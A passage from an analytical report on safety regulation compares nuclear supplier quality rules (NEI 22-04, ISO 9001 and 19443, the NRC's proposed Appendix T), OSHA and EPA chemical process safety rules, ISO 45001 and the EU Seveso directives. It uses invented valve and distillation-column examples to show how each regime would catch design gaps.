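- qualified people and procedures for special processes such as welding
- inspection by someone who did not do the work

The task is larger than the figure of 35 suggests. NEI lists 23 of those 35 as areas where a buyer might still want extra controls, because a supplier could satisfy the requirement in an unfamiliar way. That leaves 12 of the 44 for which NEI suggests no action. Some of NEI's ratings are also generous. Appendix B requires stricter control of activities that matter more to safety, and NEI counts ISO 9001 as compliant on this point while conceding that the standard is not explicitly focused on nuclear safety. A supplier that doesn't know which of its parts could cause an accident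 can't give those parts more care unless the buyer identifies them.

NEI's nine gaps omit some points on the list that the NRC's staff drew up in 2003. The staff considered ISO 9001 less definite on nonconforming items, audits and training, but NEI rates it as compliant on all three. They again disagree about how much detail a matching requirement must contain. NEI treats much of the traditional detail as the expectations of particular buyers, who may add it if they wish.

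Defect reporting needs separate treatment because suppliers outside the nuclear industry generally have no programme for complying with Part 21. Under NEI 22-04, the contract should require the supplier to tell the buyer about possible faults it discovers after delivery, since some may need a Part 21 notification. This depends on the supplier remembering and honouring an old contract. The reporting rules may also change, as the NRC proposed in September 2026 to clarify and update its requirements on defects and noncompliance, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026).

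### An invented valve purchase

Suppose a plant owner needs six valves to isolate a steam pipe. If the pipe breaks, each valve has to close within ten seconds, in steam at 170°C and possibly just after an earthquake. No NQA-1 supplier can deliver them in less than three years. A company that makes similar valves for gas terminals holds an ISO 9001 certificate and can deliver in nine months.

The ISO 9001 certificate gives the owner a useful start because an outside auditor has already found that the company controls its drawings, calibrates its gauges, keeps records, evaluates its suppliers and investigates its failures. The owner's team still samples this work, but doesn't have to teach the company how to run a quality system. The table shows what remains to be done.

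| Subject | What the certificate supports | What the buyer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company has a process for finding out and meeting customers' requirements | The closing time, steam temperature and earthquake loads, and proof that the design suits them |
| Design check | Someone verifies the design as planned | A checker other than the designer, and a test under the worst conditions |
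| Design changes | The company reviews and controls changes | Control as strict as for the original design, with approval by the original design organisation |
| Welding | Staff are competent and the company validates the process | Named welding standards, qualified welders and qualified procedures |
| Castings from a foundry | The company controls what it buys | Suitable controls at the foundry, or a foundry the buyer has approved |
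| Inspection | The company checks products against its criteria | An inspector who did not do the work, and hold points for the buyer |
| Faults found later | The company deals with nonconformities | A contractual duty to warn the buyer |

The gap assessment finds that the company's standard seal is rated for only 120°C and that welders on small valves sign off their own work. The seal's rating is ample at a gas terminal, and no customer has ever complained. The owner specifies a different seal, names a separate inspector and sets a hold point before final assembly. One prototype is tested in hot steam.

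A supplier that knows an item's purpose can correct some of its customer's mistakes. An engineer at the valve company who reads "steam at 170°C" in the order can object to the seal before the foundry pours any metal. The engineer may also know that the actuator's grease breaks down at that temperature, which the owner's team had not considered. Under dedication, the owner might have found the seal problem too, but only after buying and testing a finished valve.

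Two years after delivery, the company discovers that one batch of springs was too soft. Its gas customers get replacements at the next service. In the nuclear plant, the soft springs might make all six valves close too slowly in the same accident. Because the contract requires a warning, the plant's owner learns of the defect and can assess whether to notify the NRC. Without that clause, the company might have sent its routine service letter to a purchasing clerk who had since retired.

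The example also shows the main weakness of the approach, which is that the buyer must know enough to write a complete specification. A large utility with its own valve engineers probably does, but a small reactor developer buying its first safety-related equipment may not have such engineers.

### ISO 19443 and other supplements

If every buyer writes its own additions to ISO 9001, a supplier with four nuclear customers may receive four different lists. ISO 19443, published in May 2018, provides a single set of requirements to add to ISO 9001:2015 for companies whose products or services are important to nuclear safety. According to Sims, nuclear industry experts developed it with the IAEA. ISO has since issued a technical report, ISO/TR 4450, with guidance on applying it.

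Sims lists the standard's nuclear aims as a stronger safety culture, a graded approach to quality, common requirements across the industry and action against fraudulent items. For the valve maker, a graded approach would mean checking the spring that closes the valve more strictly than the paint. In a strong safety culture, a fitter who doubts a spring would know why it matters and feel able to stop the job. Fraudulent items include steel with a forged test certificate, which could pass through a normal purchasing system because its paperwork appears to be in order.

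Sims argues that ISO standards can satisfy Appendix B because ISO 9001 already requires a supplier to meet its customers' requirements and the applicable law. Once a nuclear order includes the relevant parts of Appendix B, a conforming supplier has to build them into its system, which would then look much like an ISO 19443 system. In *Lessons Learned from Having to Implement Concurrent NQA-1 ISO 9001 19443 Systems* (2024), the consultancy Jensen Hughes draws on running both kinds of programme side by side. It sees advantages in ISO's approach because top managers have to take part, planning gets more attention, and customer satisfaction is aligned with nuclear safety. This is a practitioner's judgement and isn't based on a comparison of defects under the two systems.

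NEI nevertheless chose plain ISO 9001 as its base. It says that few suppliers have adopted ISO 19443 and that gaps may remain between that standard and Appendix B. A supplement that few companies hold does not relieve a shortage of suppliers, and a firm with small nuclear sales may hesitate to get an extra certificate for much the same reason that it avoids NQA-1. However, adding ISO 19443 is a smaller step than adopting NQA-1, because the company can extend its existing system instead of running a second one.

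Supplements also need updating when the standard they build on changes. The 2018 text of ISO 19443 and NEI's gap analysis both refer to ISO 9001:2015, which ISO replaced in September 2026. Someone has to compare the new edition with the nuclear requirements before buyers can rely on certificates to it as they did on certificates to the 2015 edition.

Other industries also build on ISO 9001. ISO 13485 adapts its approach to medical devices, ISO 22163 to railways and API Q1 to oil and gas equipment. NEI cites these standards as evidence that a general base can serve industries where failures are dangerous, but it does not compare failure rates before and after those industries adopted them.

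### Conformity and performance

By January 2026 NEI had broadened its criticism to Appendix B itself. In the slides *A 21st Century Nuclear Industry Needs a 21st Century Quality Approach*, Richter (2026) describes Appendix B as a checklist from the era of reactor construction that puts proof of conformity ahead of performance and inspection ahead of prevention, and does not make the whole organisation responsible for quality. Richter proposes a short NRC regulation requiring a quality management system. Companies would then choose a recognised standard, such as ISO 9001 with ISO 19443, NQA-1 or the aerospace standard AS 9100, and industry practice would supply the detail.

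The criticism is most persuasive for equipment that runs every day. If a cooling pump has worked for ten years, its service record may be more informative than a file of inspection forms. Emergency equipment has no such record, so evidence that it matches a tested design may be the best substitute. Richter also says that how well a company carries out a standard matters more than which standard it uses. If so, changing the standard would do little for quality by itself, and the main gain would be a wider choice of suppliers.

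Much of Richter's case rests on the NRC's Information Notice 2025-06. He reads it as evidence that dedication is failing in practice, citing repeated findings that buyers had not identified critical characteristics, had incomplete documentation or had failed to control digital devices embedded in equipment. He blames buying items built to unknown requirements, and says that strict reliance on Appendix B and NQA-1 creates a "perverse incentive" to take this riskier route. He argues that a recognised quality standard, with nuclear requirements in the contract, would directly prevent these failures.

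The NRC describes the notice more modestly. *NRC QA Update*, a presentation by Diaz-Castillo, an engineer in the agency's vendor inspection branch, says the notice is meant to alert the industry to lessons from inspections of how nuclear power plants carry out commercial-grade dedication. The claim that ISO 9001 suppliers would do better is NEI's own inference, and inspections that cover only dedication could not establish it.

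The inference is stronger for some failures than for others. A manufacturer knows whether its relay contains a chip, so a contract that requires it to declare digital parts should help. The manufacturer can also produce documents during manufacture that a buyer would struggle to reconstruct afterwards. But if a buyer's engineers overlook a critical characteristic, they may also leave it out of the purchase specification, and the supplier would then have no requirement for it. NEI's approach would help in that case only if someone at the supplier noticed the omission.

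NEI's view of dedication had changed within a few months. In May 2025 it called the existing approaches, including dedication, effective but perhaps not the most efficient way to expand supply. The notice may have given it good reason to reconsider. Even so, Richter's slides give no figures for how often dedication fails or how many owners choose it because they can't find an NQA-1 supplier. Such figures would show how strong the perverse incentive is.

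### The NRC's review and its own proposal

On 22 May 2025, NEI asked the NRC by letter to endorse the guidance (Nichol, 2025, *Request for Endorsement and Fee Exemption for NEI 22-04, Revision 0*). Endorsement would give all buyers an accepted alternative to NQA-1, so they would not each have to persuade the NRC separately.

ASME's committee objected in early September. On 18 September, NRC staff met NEI to clarify the request and offer preliminary feedback. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) shows that the staff planned to follow the meeting with a "Critical Flaw Letter". Diaz-Castillo's later presentation lists the review as ongoing. In early 2026, NRC told vendors in a newsletter that correspondence on NEI's technical reports was still in preparation. No endorsement appears to have followed.

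Meanwhile, on 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a large revision of its reactor rules that includes an "internationally aligned quality assurance framework" (NRC, 2026). The proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add an Appendix T, based on ISO 19443, as a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. The NRC says commenters find Appendix B inflexible, outdated on software and additive manufacturing (3D printing), unfamiliar to many suppliers and out of step with international standards.

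Appendix T would replace the 18 criteria with 11, covering management, the performance of work, and assessment, plus separate requirements for software. An applicant would submit its whole quality management system for approval and need further approval before changing it. The applicant would choose NQA-1 or another suitable industry standard and explain in its system how it closes any gaps between that standard and Appendix T. This is close to NEI's gap assessment, except that the plant applicant would assess its whole programme and the NRC would review the result.

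Only applicants for construction permits and operating or combined licences could use Appendix T, and only for what the NRC calls an nth-of-a-kind plant, one that repeats a design already built and operated at commercial scale. The application must name the original plant, and any departures from it must not change the classification, design, manufacture, construction or operation of the equipment described in the original's licensing documents.

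Many of the buyers NEI wants to help would therefore not benefit from Appendix T at first. A developer building the first unit of a new reactor would stay under Appendix B. Under the NRC's definition, so would a developer that starts a second unit before the first has operated. Owners of existing plants who need replacement valves are not eligible to apply either. A decision on NEI 22-04 would matter more to all of these buyers.

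For eligible plants, the change could go further than NEI's proposal in one respect, because the NRC says it may no longer need to oversee the suppliers of applicants with approved programmes. It reasons that the original plant will already have shown that the list of safety equipment, the finished designs and the manufacturing methods are acceptable. The NRC inspects vendors partly because those details are often missing when it licenses a first plant.

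This reasoning works better for designs than for production. A proven valve design is still proven at the tenth plant, but by then the foundry may have a new owner, a new source of steel or a worn furnace. One bad batch could then go into every emergency valve at that plant. Appendix T would require applicants to audit their suppliers and correct failures, but applicants have schedules to meet, and the regulator would no longer make its occasional visits to the factory.

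The independence requirements are also somewhat uncertain. In explaining the 11 criteria, the NRC says that people who assess the quality programme must have enough authority and freedom from their management, but it doesn't mention such separation for people who inspect items or verify designs. NQA-1 already includes rules for that separation, while an applicant that selects ISO 9001 would have to add them, as NEI's own analysis recommends.

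The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, and comments closed on 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a summary posted on an industry forum, gave December as the expected date of the final version. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC completed a different rule, on the use of data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) reported that the completed rule was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order behind both rules.

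## US process safety management: a required management system for chemical hazards

US nuclear law covers a fairly small number of similar plants, so the regulator can work out much of what they need and write it into the rules. Companies with chemical hazards vary much more. One makes chlorine, another freezes chickens with ammonia, and a third changes its products every few months. US law therefore relies on management-based regulation for chemical hazards. OSHA's process safety standard protects workers, and a parallel Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme protects people who live nearby.

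### When the law should require a management system

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the main theory of this arrangement. It divides a company's work into three stages at which a regulator can intervene: planning, acting and output. Technical rules prescribe actions, such as fitting a certain guard to every saw. Performance targets limit outputs, such as the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the company to look for hazards and decide what to do about them.

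Which approach is likely to work best depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure results, and on how much companies differ from one another and change from year to year.

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Technical rules or performance targets | Performance targets |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Technical rules | Management-based regulation |

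Chemical accidents are suited to regulation that requires companies to manage their own risks. An inspector can measure a plant's emissions but not its yearly chance of an explosion, and even twenty years without an accident is weak evidence of what that chance is. Detailed technical rules do not fit well either, because OSHA's standard covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. The people who run a plant know details such as which valve sticks in cold weather. They can also choose cheaper or better precautions than the government would have prescribed, and may take rules they wrote themselves more seriously.

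However, a company may know its hazards best and still have no reason to look for them. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a company that sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will do the exercise if it costs less. But the exercise might also have a 10% chance of uncovering a problem that the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million, with all the benefit going to the public. The expected result is then a loss of $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), so the company would rather not do the exercise.

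A law that only required companies to carry out their plans could therefore discourage planning. If the analysis costs $50,000, the company in the example loses $150,000 on average by doing it, so the expected penalty for skipping it has to be higher. If inspectors would catch only one missing analysis in five, the fine has to exceed $750,000. The company also needs a reason to fix the $2 million problem once it has found it.

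Sometimes the law only needs to require planning. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. About 80% of the facilities in one survey still carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of these saved money. Voluntary standards such as ISO 14001 suit companies that already gain from both planning and acting. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is that companies lack enough reason to do either, and the law then has to require both. This seems right for rare chemical disasters, since a manager who saves money on maintenance will usually have moved to another job before any accident happens.

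### What inspectors have to be able to judge

An inspector enforcing a technical rule can check, for example, whether a saw has its guard on. Under management-based regulation, inspectors need to see how the company reached its conclusions, judge whether the evidence supports them, and check that the company is doing what it planned. Judging the evidence is the hardest of these tasks. A company has little reason to record a hazard that is expensive to fix and that no inspector would notice, and the hazards it leaves out are often ones that only its own experts could have found.

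US food safety shows what happens when inspectors lack that knowledge. In the late 1990s, the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse where contamination could enter and to control those points. The inspectors it already had at every plant had learned to judge carcasses by sight and smell. They could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was sound. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of these had incomplete hazard analyses.

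Salmonella in the department's samples nevertheless fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that this before-and-after comparison doesn't control for other causes. Still, the drop is some evidence that a required analysis can be useful even when it has gaps. Missing a hazard may matter more in a chemical plant, where one overlooked reaction can destroy the building.

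More detailed rules would make inspection easier, but they would remove some of the flexibility that justifies the approach. Regulators can put general duties in the binding rule and the detail in optional guidance, as OSHA does. They can also let companies hire outside auditors, which saves public money, but auditors may be lenient with the clients who pay them.

### OSHA's standard: origin and scope

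In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Explosions at a Phillips plant in 1989 and an ARCO plant in 1990, both in Texas, killed a total of 40 workers. OSHA proposed a process safety standard in 1990. Congress amended the Clean Air Act that year to require such a standard, which had to include a list of dangerous chemicals and a set of management practices for companies that hold more than a specified amount of them.

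OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, the final rule issued in February 1992, gives its purpose as protecting employees by preventing chemical accidents or minimising their consequences. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the text in force in August 2026, lists more than a hundred chemicals with their threshold quantities, including 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) for ammonia, 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 250 pounds for methyl isocyanate. For most flammable gases and liquids the threshold is 10,000 pounds. Connected vessels count as a single process, so a company can't avoid the standard by dividing its stock between tanks joined by a pipe.

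A threshold makes it clear whether the rule applies, but it leaves out sites that are almost as dangerous as those it covers. A site with 1,400 pounds of chlorine is outside the standard, although a release there could be almost as bad as one from a site with 1,500 pounds. OSHA's optional guidance encourages smaller businesses to consider holding less, or dispersing the stock so that one release can't cause another. Holding less usually reduces the danger because less can escape. But if the site then needs twice as many deliveries, workers will connect and disconnect hoses twice as often, which creates more chances for a leak.

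### The 14 elements

The standard's duties fall under 14 headings, usually called elements.

| Element | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Employee participation | Consult workers on the hazard analysis and the other elements, and give them access to the results |
| Process safety information | Compile written data on the chemicals, the technology and the equipment |
| Process hazard analysis | Identify, evaluate and control the hazards of each process |
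| Operating procedures | Write instructions and limits for every phase, including emergency shutdown, and certify each year that they are current |
| Training | Train operators before they run a process, and again at least every three years |
| Contractors | Evaluate contractors' safety records and tell them about the hazards |
| Pre-startup safety review | Confirm that a new or significantly modified facility is ready before chemicals enter |
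| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair the equipment that contains or controls the chemicals |
| Hot work permit | Issue a permit for welding and similar work on or near the process |
| Management of change | Review modifications before making them |
| Incident investigation | Start within 48 hours after a catastrophic release or an event that could reasonably have led to one |
| Emergency planning and response | Have a plan for the whole plant that also covers small releases |
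| Compliance audits | Check compliance at least every three years |
| Trade secrets | Give the people who do this work the information they need, even if it is confidential |

Many of these headings would fit a general management standard, but the technical content under them is specific to chemical processes. For instance, the process safety information must include the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow, the effects of mixing the wrong materials, and the design basis for the pressure relief system. The employer must also document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which in effect means the codes of bodies such as ASME and the American Petroleum Institute. So OSHA lets the employer choose how to comply, but the employer must be able to defend that choice by the standards of the engineering profession.

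#### Process hazard analysis

The employer can choose from several methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes one section of the plant at a time and considers what would happen if the flow were higher or lower than intended, or reversed. Reverse flow in a chlorine line, for example, might let water into a steel tank, where wet chlorine would quickly corrode the wall. OSHA's guidance says that a simpler method, the checklist, works well for stable processes but can miss recent changes.

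The hazard analysis team must include people with expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee with experience of the particular process, and someone who knows the analysis method. The team must consider earlier incidents, human factors, the location of buildings, and what happens if the controls fail. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations promptly, document how they were resolved, and set a schedule for the work. A qualified team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years.

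OSHA's standard does not set a maximum level of tolerable risk, to use Guide 51's term. It requires companies to make a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects on employees, then lets them decide how much protection is enough. So two competent teams could study the same tank and disagree on whether it needs a second shut-off valve.

#### Mechanical integrity

The mechanical integrity element covers vessels, pipes, relief devices, emergency shutdown systems, controls and pumps. The employer must have written maintenance procedures and trained maintenance staff. It must test the equipment as often as manufacturers and good engineering practice recommend, or more often if experience shows a need. Each record must identify the equipment, the date, the person who did the test, the test performed and the result.

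If a pipe wall has become thinner than its limit, the employer must repair it before further use, or within a safe and timely period while taking other precautions. The second option is practical because shutting down a large unit can itself be dangerous, but it leaves room for argument about how long a temporary clamp can stay in place. The employer must also make sure that spare parts suit the process. This requirement is much lighter than the nuclear purchasing rules and doesn't require suppliers to have a quality programme.

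#### Management of change

The employer must have written procedures for every change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that meets the design specification. Before making a change, the employer has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Affected workers need training before the unit restarts. If the change makes the process safety information out of date, the employer must update it.

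The exception for replacements in kind means a plant doesn't have to review every new gasket, but it relies on the specification being complete. Suppose a purchasing clerk replaces a steel gasket with a cheaper one of the same size and pressure rating. If the specification covers size and pressure but not resistance to acid, the new gasket appears to qualify, and no engineer reviews it.

#### The three-yearly audit

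At least every three years, the employer must certify that it has evaluated its compliance to check that its procedures are adequate and staff follow them. At least one member of the audit team must know the process. The employer must document its response to each finding and keep the two most recent audit reports.

The standard does not require independent auditors, so a plant's own engineers may audit a system they helped to design. ISO certification is stricter in this respect because it brings in an outside auditor every year, though that auditor may know much less about the chemistry than the plant's engineers do. The employer also does not have to submit its hazard analysis or audits to OSHA for approval. Unless an inspector visits, the quality of both depends largely on the company.

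### EPA's programme for people outside the fence

OSHA's hazard analysis deals with effects on employees. A company with a chlorine tank next to a town could therefore meet that requirement without estimating how far a gas cloud would travel into the town. EPA issued its own rules in 1996, under the same Clean Air Act amendments, to cover this gap. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes what the Risk Management Program adds:

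- an analysis of the worst-case release and its effects off the site
- a review of the site's accident history
- coordination of emergency procedures with local responders
- a risk management plan that summarises the programme, which the company must file with EPA

The duties increase with the threat to the public. Program 1 has the fewest and covers processes with no homes, schools or other public places within reach of the worst-case release and no accident with off-site consequences in the previous five years. Program 3 applies mainly to processes under OSHA's standard, and its prevention rules are almost identical to OSHA's, so a company can run one system for both agencies. Program 2 covers the rest, often simpler processes at smaller businesses. It requires less paperwork because it omits management of change and the pre-startup review, the two elements most likely to catch a badly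 planned modification.

EPA can inspect a site without notice, and it has a list of where the covered sites are and what they hold. Fire crews can use the plan before an emergency to learn, for example, that water would make a particular spill worse.

### The dispute over the 2024 amendments

EPA has alternately tightened and loosened its rules since 2017. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts that the agency added requirements in 2017, paused the key ones, removed or modified some of them in 2019, and restored many of them in 2024. The 2024 amendments required many refineries and chemical plants to analyse safer technologies and alternatives, such as a less toxic catalyst. The amendments also expanded the use of outside auditors, gave workers a role in stopping unsafe work, and let people living nearby request information about chemical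 hazards.

In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the amendments, which it argued were costly and made plants more vulnerable to attack. Its proposal of 24 February 2026 would remove most of them. According to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), existing plants would no longer have to analyse safer alternatives, but certain newly built processes would have to. EPA would either drop the audit requirement or limit it to facilities with two accidents in five years. EPA itself would publish some of the information that neighbours can now request from companies.

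The proposal drew about 31,000 comments. In August 2026 it was still under review, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year. EPA does not appear to have issued one by mid-November. Until it does, the 2024 amendments remain law, although many of their duties have not yet taken effect. Another law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *EPA Finalizes Changes to the Clean Air Act's Risk Management Program*, says companies had three years to comply with many of these duties, which means until 2027.

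EPA justifies the cuts partly by the lack of specific data showing that the requirements prevent releases. That is weak evidence against the requirements, because most of the 2017 ones never took effect and many of the 2024 ones are not yet due. Their supporters cannot point to results either. EPA's case on cost is more concrete. It estimates net savings of roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. About two-thirds of the gross savings, or $169 million a year, come from companies no longer putting safer alternatives into practice. If that estimate is right, the amendments would have led to many physical changes at plants. The disagreement is then mostly about whether those changes are worth the cost, which depends on how many accidents they would prevent, and EPA has no good figure for that.

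### How ISO 45001 compares

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published a fuller list of 20 process safety elements in 2007. They fall into four groups: commitment to process safety, understanding hazards and risks, managing risk, and learning from experience. *Managing Process Safety* (2019), from the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, maps these elements to the clauses of ISO 45001:2018 and finds some counterpart for each. It warns against treating the mapping as a close match, and offers it as a guide to where a company could manage process safety and occupational health and safety together.

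The word "process" often causes confusion. In process safety it means the physical work of heating, mixing or storing chemicals. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety notes that in ISO 45001 it means an administrative process, such as reporting incidents or consulting staff. A company can therefore have every process ISO 45001 requires and still know little about what happens inside its reactor.

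The two lists match fairly well on training, emergency response, incident investigation, internal audits and management review. The elements below have much looser counterparts in ISO 45001, judging by the technical work they involve.

| Process safety element | Where the mapping places it in ISO 45001 | Technical work involved | OSHA's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process knowledge management | Planning and support | Keeping design data, such as the flow a relief valve has to handle | Process safety information |
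| Asset integrity and reliability | Support and monitoring | Inspecting and testing vessels, pipes and relief valves | Mechanical integrity |
| Management of change | Support | Checking a modification against the design before making it | Management of change |
| Operational readiness | Operational planning and control | Checking a unit before chemicals enter | Pre-startup safety review |
| Stakeholder outreach | Leadership and worker participation | Working with neighbours and local authorities | None, but EPA's programme covers part of it |

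The mapping slightly understates ISO 45001's coverage of management of change, because the standard has a short clause on controlling planned changes (8.1.3). According to the mapping, the standard's most significant reference to process safety design is its requirement that companies identifying hazards take account of the design of work areas, processes, installations, machinery and operating procedures, including how well these suit the workers. A chemical engineer could interpret this item broadly, but the standard does not oblige anyone to do so.

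ISO 45001 goes further than OSHA's standard in other areas. The OSHA standard has no element for leadership, safety culture, performance measures or review by top management, all of which are in the list of 20 elements. A plant manager could meet many of OSHA's requirements by delegating them to a capable engineer. ISO 45001 requires senior managers to review the system themselves, which gives the engineer a regular opportunity to tell them, for example, that the maintenance budget is too small.

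### An invented throughput increase

Suppose a plant separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons in a distillation column. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. If the cooling water fails, the liquid keeps boiling but the vapour can no longer condense. A relief valve then has to release the vapour to a flare before the pressure damages the column.

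At full load the column produces 20 tonnes of vapour an hour. The valve can pass 22 tonnes an hour at the highest pressure the design code allows. Demand for propane is high, so the managers decide to raise throughput by 20% with a larger feed pump and more steam. The vapour will also increase by 20%, to 24 tonnes an hour, 2 more than the valve can release. Nobody will notice this in normal operation, because the valve stays shut.

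Under ISO 45001, the plant treats the increase as a planned change. A team consults the operators, looks for hazards and assesses the risks using the company's own method. It finds that the new pump is loud, a hot pipe now runs close to a walkway, and more tankers will cross the yard. The plant buys hearing protection, insulates the pipe, repaints the traffic lanes, trains the operators and records everything. A certification auditor who samples the file finds that the plant managed the change well.

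The team may also find the undersized valve, and probably will if it includes a good process engineer, since the item on the design of installations gives the engineer a reason to raise the subject. But ISO 45001 does not mention relief systems or require a record of how engineers sized them, so the plant can conform without anyone comparing 24 with 22. In the United States, ISO 45001 would also help indirectly, because a conforming company has to identify the laws that apply to it, including OSHA's standard.

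The column and its connected vessels hold 40 tonnes of propane, well above the 4.5-tonne threshold, so OSHA's standard applies. The larger pump does not meet the original specification, so it is not a replacement in kind, and the employer must follow the management of change procedure before installing it.

An engineer now has to explain the technical basis of the change and its effect on safety. The process safety information shows that the relief valve was designed to discharge 20 tonnes an hour if cooling water is lost. The engineer repeats the calculation for the new load, gets 24 tonnes an hour, and sees that the valve is too small. **Plant staff should find the problem at this step**, while the pump is still on order and they can fix it by choosing a larger valve or a smaller increase.

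If the engineer instead writes "no effect on safety" and moves on, later steps offer further chances:

1. The plant has to update its process safety information. Whoever writes down the new relief load needs a figure for it, and may notice that it exceeds the valve's capacity.
2. Before startup, reviewers must confirm that the equipment meets its design specifications and that the plant has completed the management of change procedure. A missing relief calculation should stop the restart.
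3. Within three years, auditors may pick this change from the files and ask for the calculation.
4. Within five years, a team has to revalidate the hazard analysis. If it uses a HAZOP, it will ask what happens when the pressure in the column is too high, and should check the valve.

Routine maintenance probably would not reveal that the valve is the wrong size. A technician would take it to a workshop, confirm that it opens at the right pressure, and return it with a clean record.

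OSHA's standard gives the plant several chances to find the mistake, but each depends on someone doing the calculation properly. The standard does not expressly require a new hazard analysis for every modified unit, so a weak change review can leave the column underprotected for years. Gradual increases are even harder to catch. If operators gain 2% a year by opening the steam valve a little further, the vapour load will pass 22 tonnes an hour in the fifth year (20 × 1.02^5 ≈ 22.1). If the plant based its written flow limit on the relief valve's capacity, the operators would reach that limit first and have to stop. If the limit is instead well above the normal flow, each small increase looks like normal operation, and nobody may compare the load with the valve's capacity until the five-yearly revalidation.

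## The Seveso directives: management systems within reporting, planning and inspection duties

In the propane example, the relief valve calculation stayed in the plant's own files, where an OSHA official would see it only during an inspection. The European Union also requires companies with large stocks of dangerous substances to manage their hazards systematically, but it adds further duties for both companies and public authorities. Operators of larger sites must describe their management system in a report that a public authority examines. Authorities must also inspect the sites, plan for accidents that spread beyond them, and keep new housing at a suitable distance.

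### From the 1976 release to the 2012 directive

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical factory in Meda, north of Milan, and a cloud containing dioxin drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities about the dioxin, and evacuation of the worst-affected area began only after about two weeks. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) recounts how the disaster led to the first Seveso directive in 1982. The directive required companies to identify their major hazards, take precautions and give the authorities the information they would need in an emergency.

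The second directive, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), made management systems part of the law. *Guidelines on a Major Accident Prevention Policy and Safety Management System*, the official guidance edited by Mitchison and Porter, says this was because management failures had contributed to more than 85% of the accidents that countries reported under the 1982 directive. That figure can't show how much a compulsory system would help. An investigator who looks for a management failure behind a broken valve can nearly always find one, such as a late inspection or an unclear instruction, and the figure includes no comparison with sites that had the same failings and no accident.

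The idea also had a British source. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. A report for Seveso inspectors, *Assessment of Safety Management Systems of Major Hazard Sites* (Hailwood, Wood and Dräger, 2014), traces the duty to "demonstrate" a safety management system to the inquiry that followed. The inquiry also recommended that inspectors pay as much attention to management as to technical standards.

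The 1996 directive also added rules on land-use planning and changed how the law identifies dangerous sites. According to legalblog.ie's *Major Accident Hazards [EU]*, the directive cut the list of named substances from 180 to 50 but added general categories, such as toxic or flammable, which broadened its scope in practice. An amendment in 2003 extended it to some mining operations. The current law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III, aligned the categories with the EU's newer chemical classification system and strengthened the rules on inspections and public information. Member states had to apply it from June 2015.

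### Tiers and the addition rule

Seveso III sets two threshold quantities for each substance or category. A site that reaches the lower threshold is lower-tier, and one that reaches the higher threshold is upper-tier and has more duties. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 11,059 sites in 2022, of which about 43% were upper-tier. Many were not chemical factories, including the 15% in power generation and supply and the 11% in fuel storage.

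Annex I of the directive also has an addition rule for sites that hold several substances. The company divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the fractions. If the total is 1 or more, the directive covers the site.

| | Chlorine | Ammonia | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on site | 6 tonnes | 30 tonnes | |
| Lower-tier threshold | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes | |
| Fraction of the lower threshold | 6/10 = 0.6 | 30/50 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
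| Upper-tier threshold | 25 tonnes | 200 tonnes | |
| Fraction of the upper threshold | 6/25 = 0.24 | 30/200 = 0.15 | 0.39 |

The site is lower-tier although neither gas reaches its own lower-tier threshold. If the company kept the same amount of ammonia and bought more chlorine, the site would become upper-tier at 21.25 tonnes of chlorine (21.25/25 + 0.15 = 1), which is below chlorine's own upper-tier threshold of 25 tonnes.

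Companies do this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. Chlorine and ammonia are both toxic to inhale, so they count towards the health sum. Liquefied petroleum gas burns but isn't toxic in this sense, so a tank of it would not count towards that sum.

The rule stops a company from avoiding the law by holding several similar substances, each just below its threshold. However, the thresholds are high by American standards. OSHA's threshold for chlorine is about 0.7 tonnes, so the American rules would cover a site with 5 tonnes of chlorine and nothing else, but Seveso III would not.

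### What the operator must do

#### Notification and prevention policy

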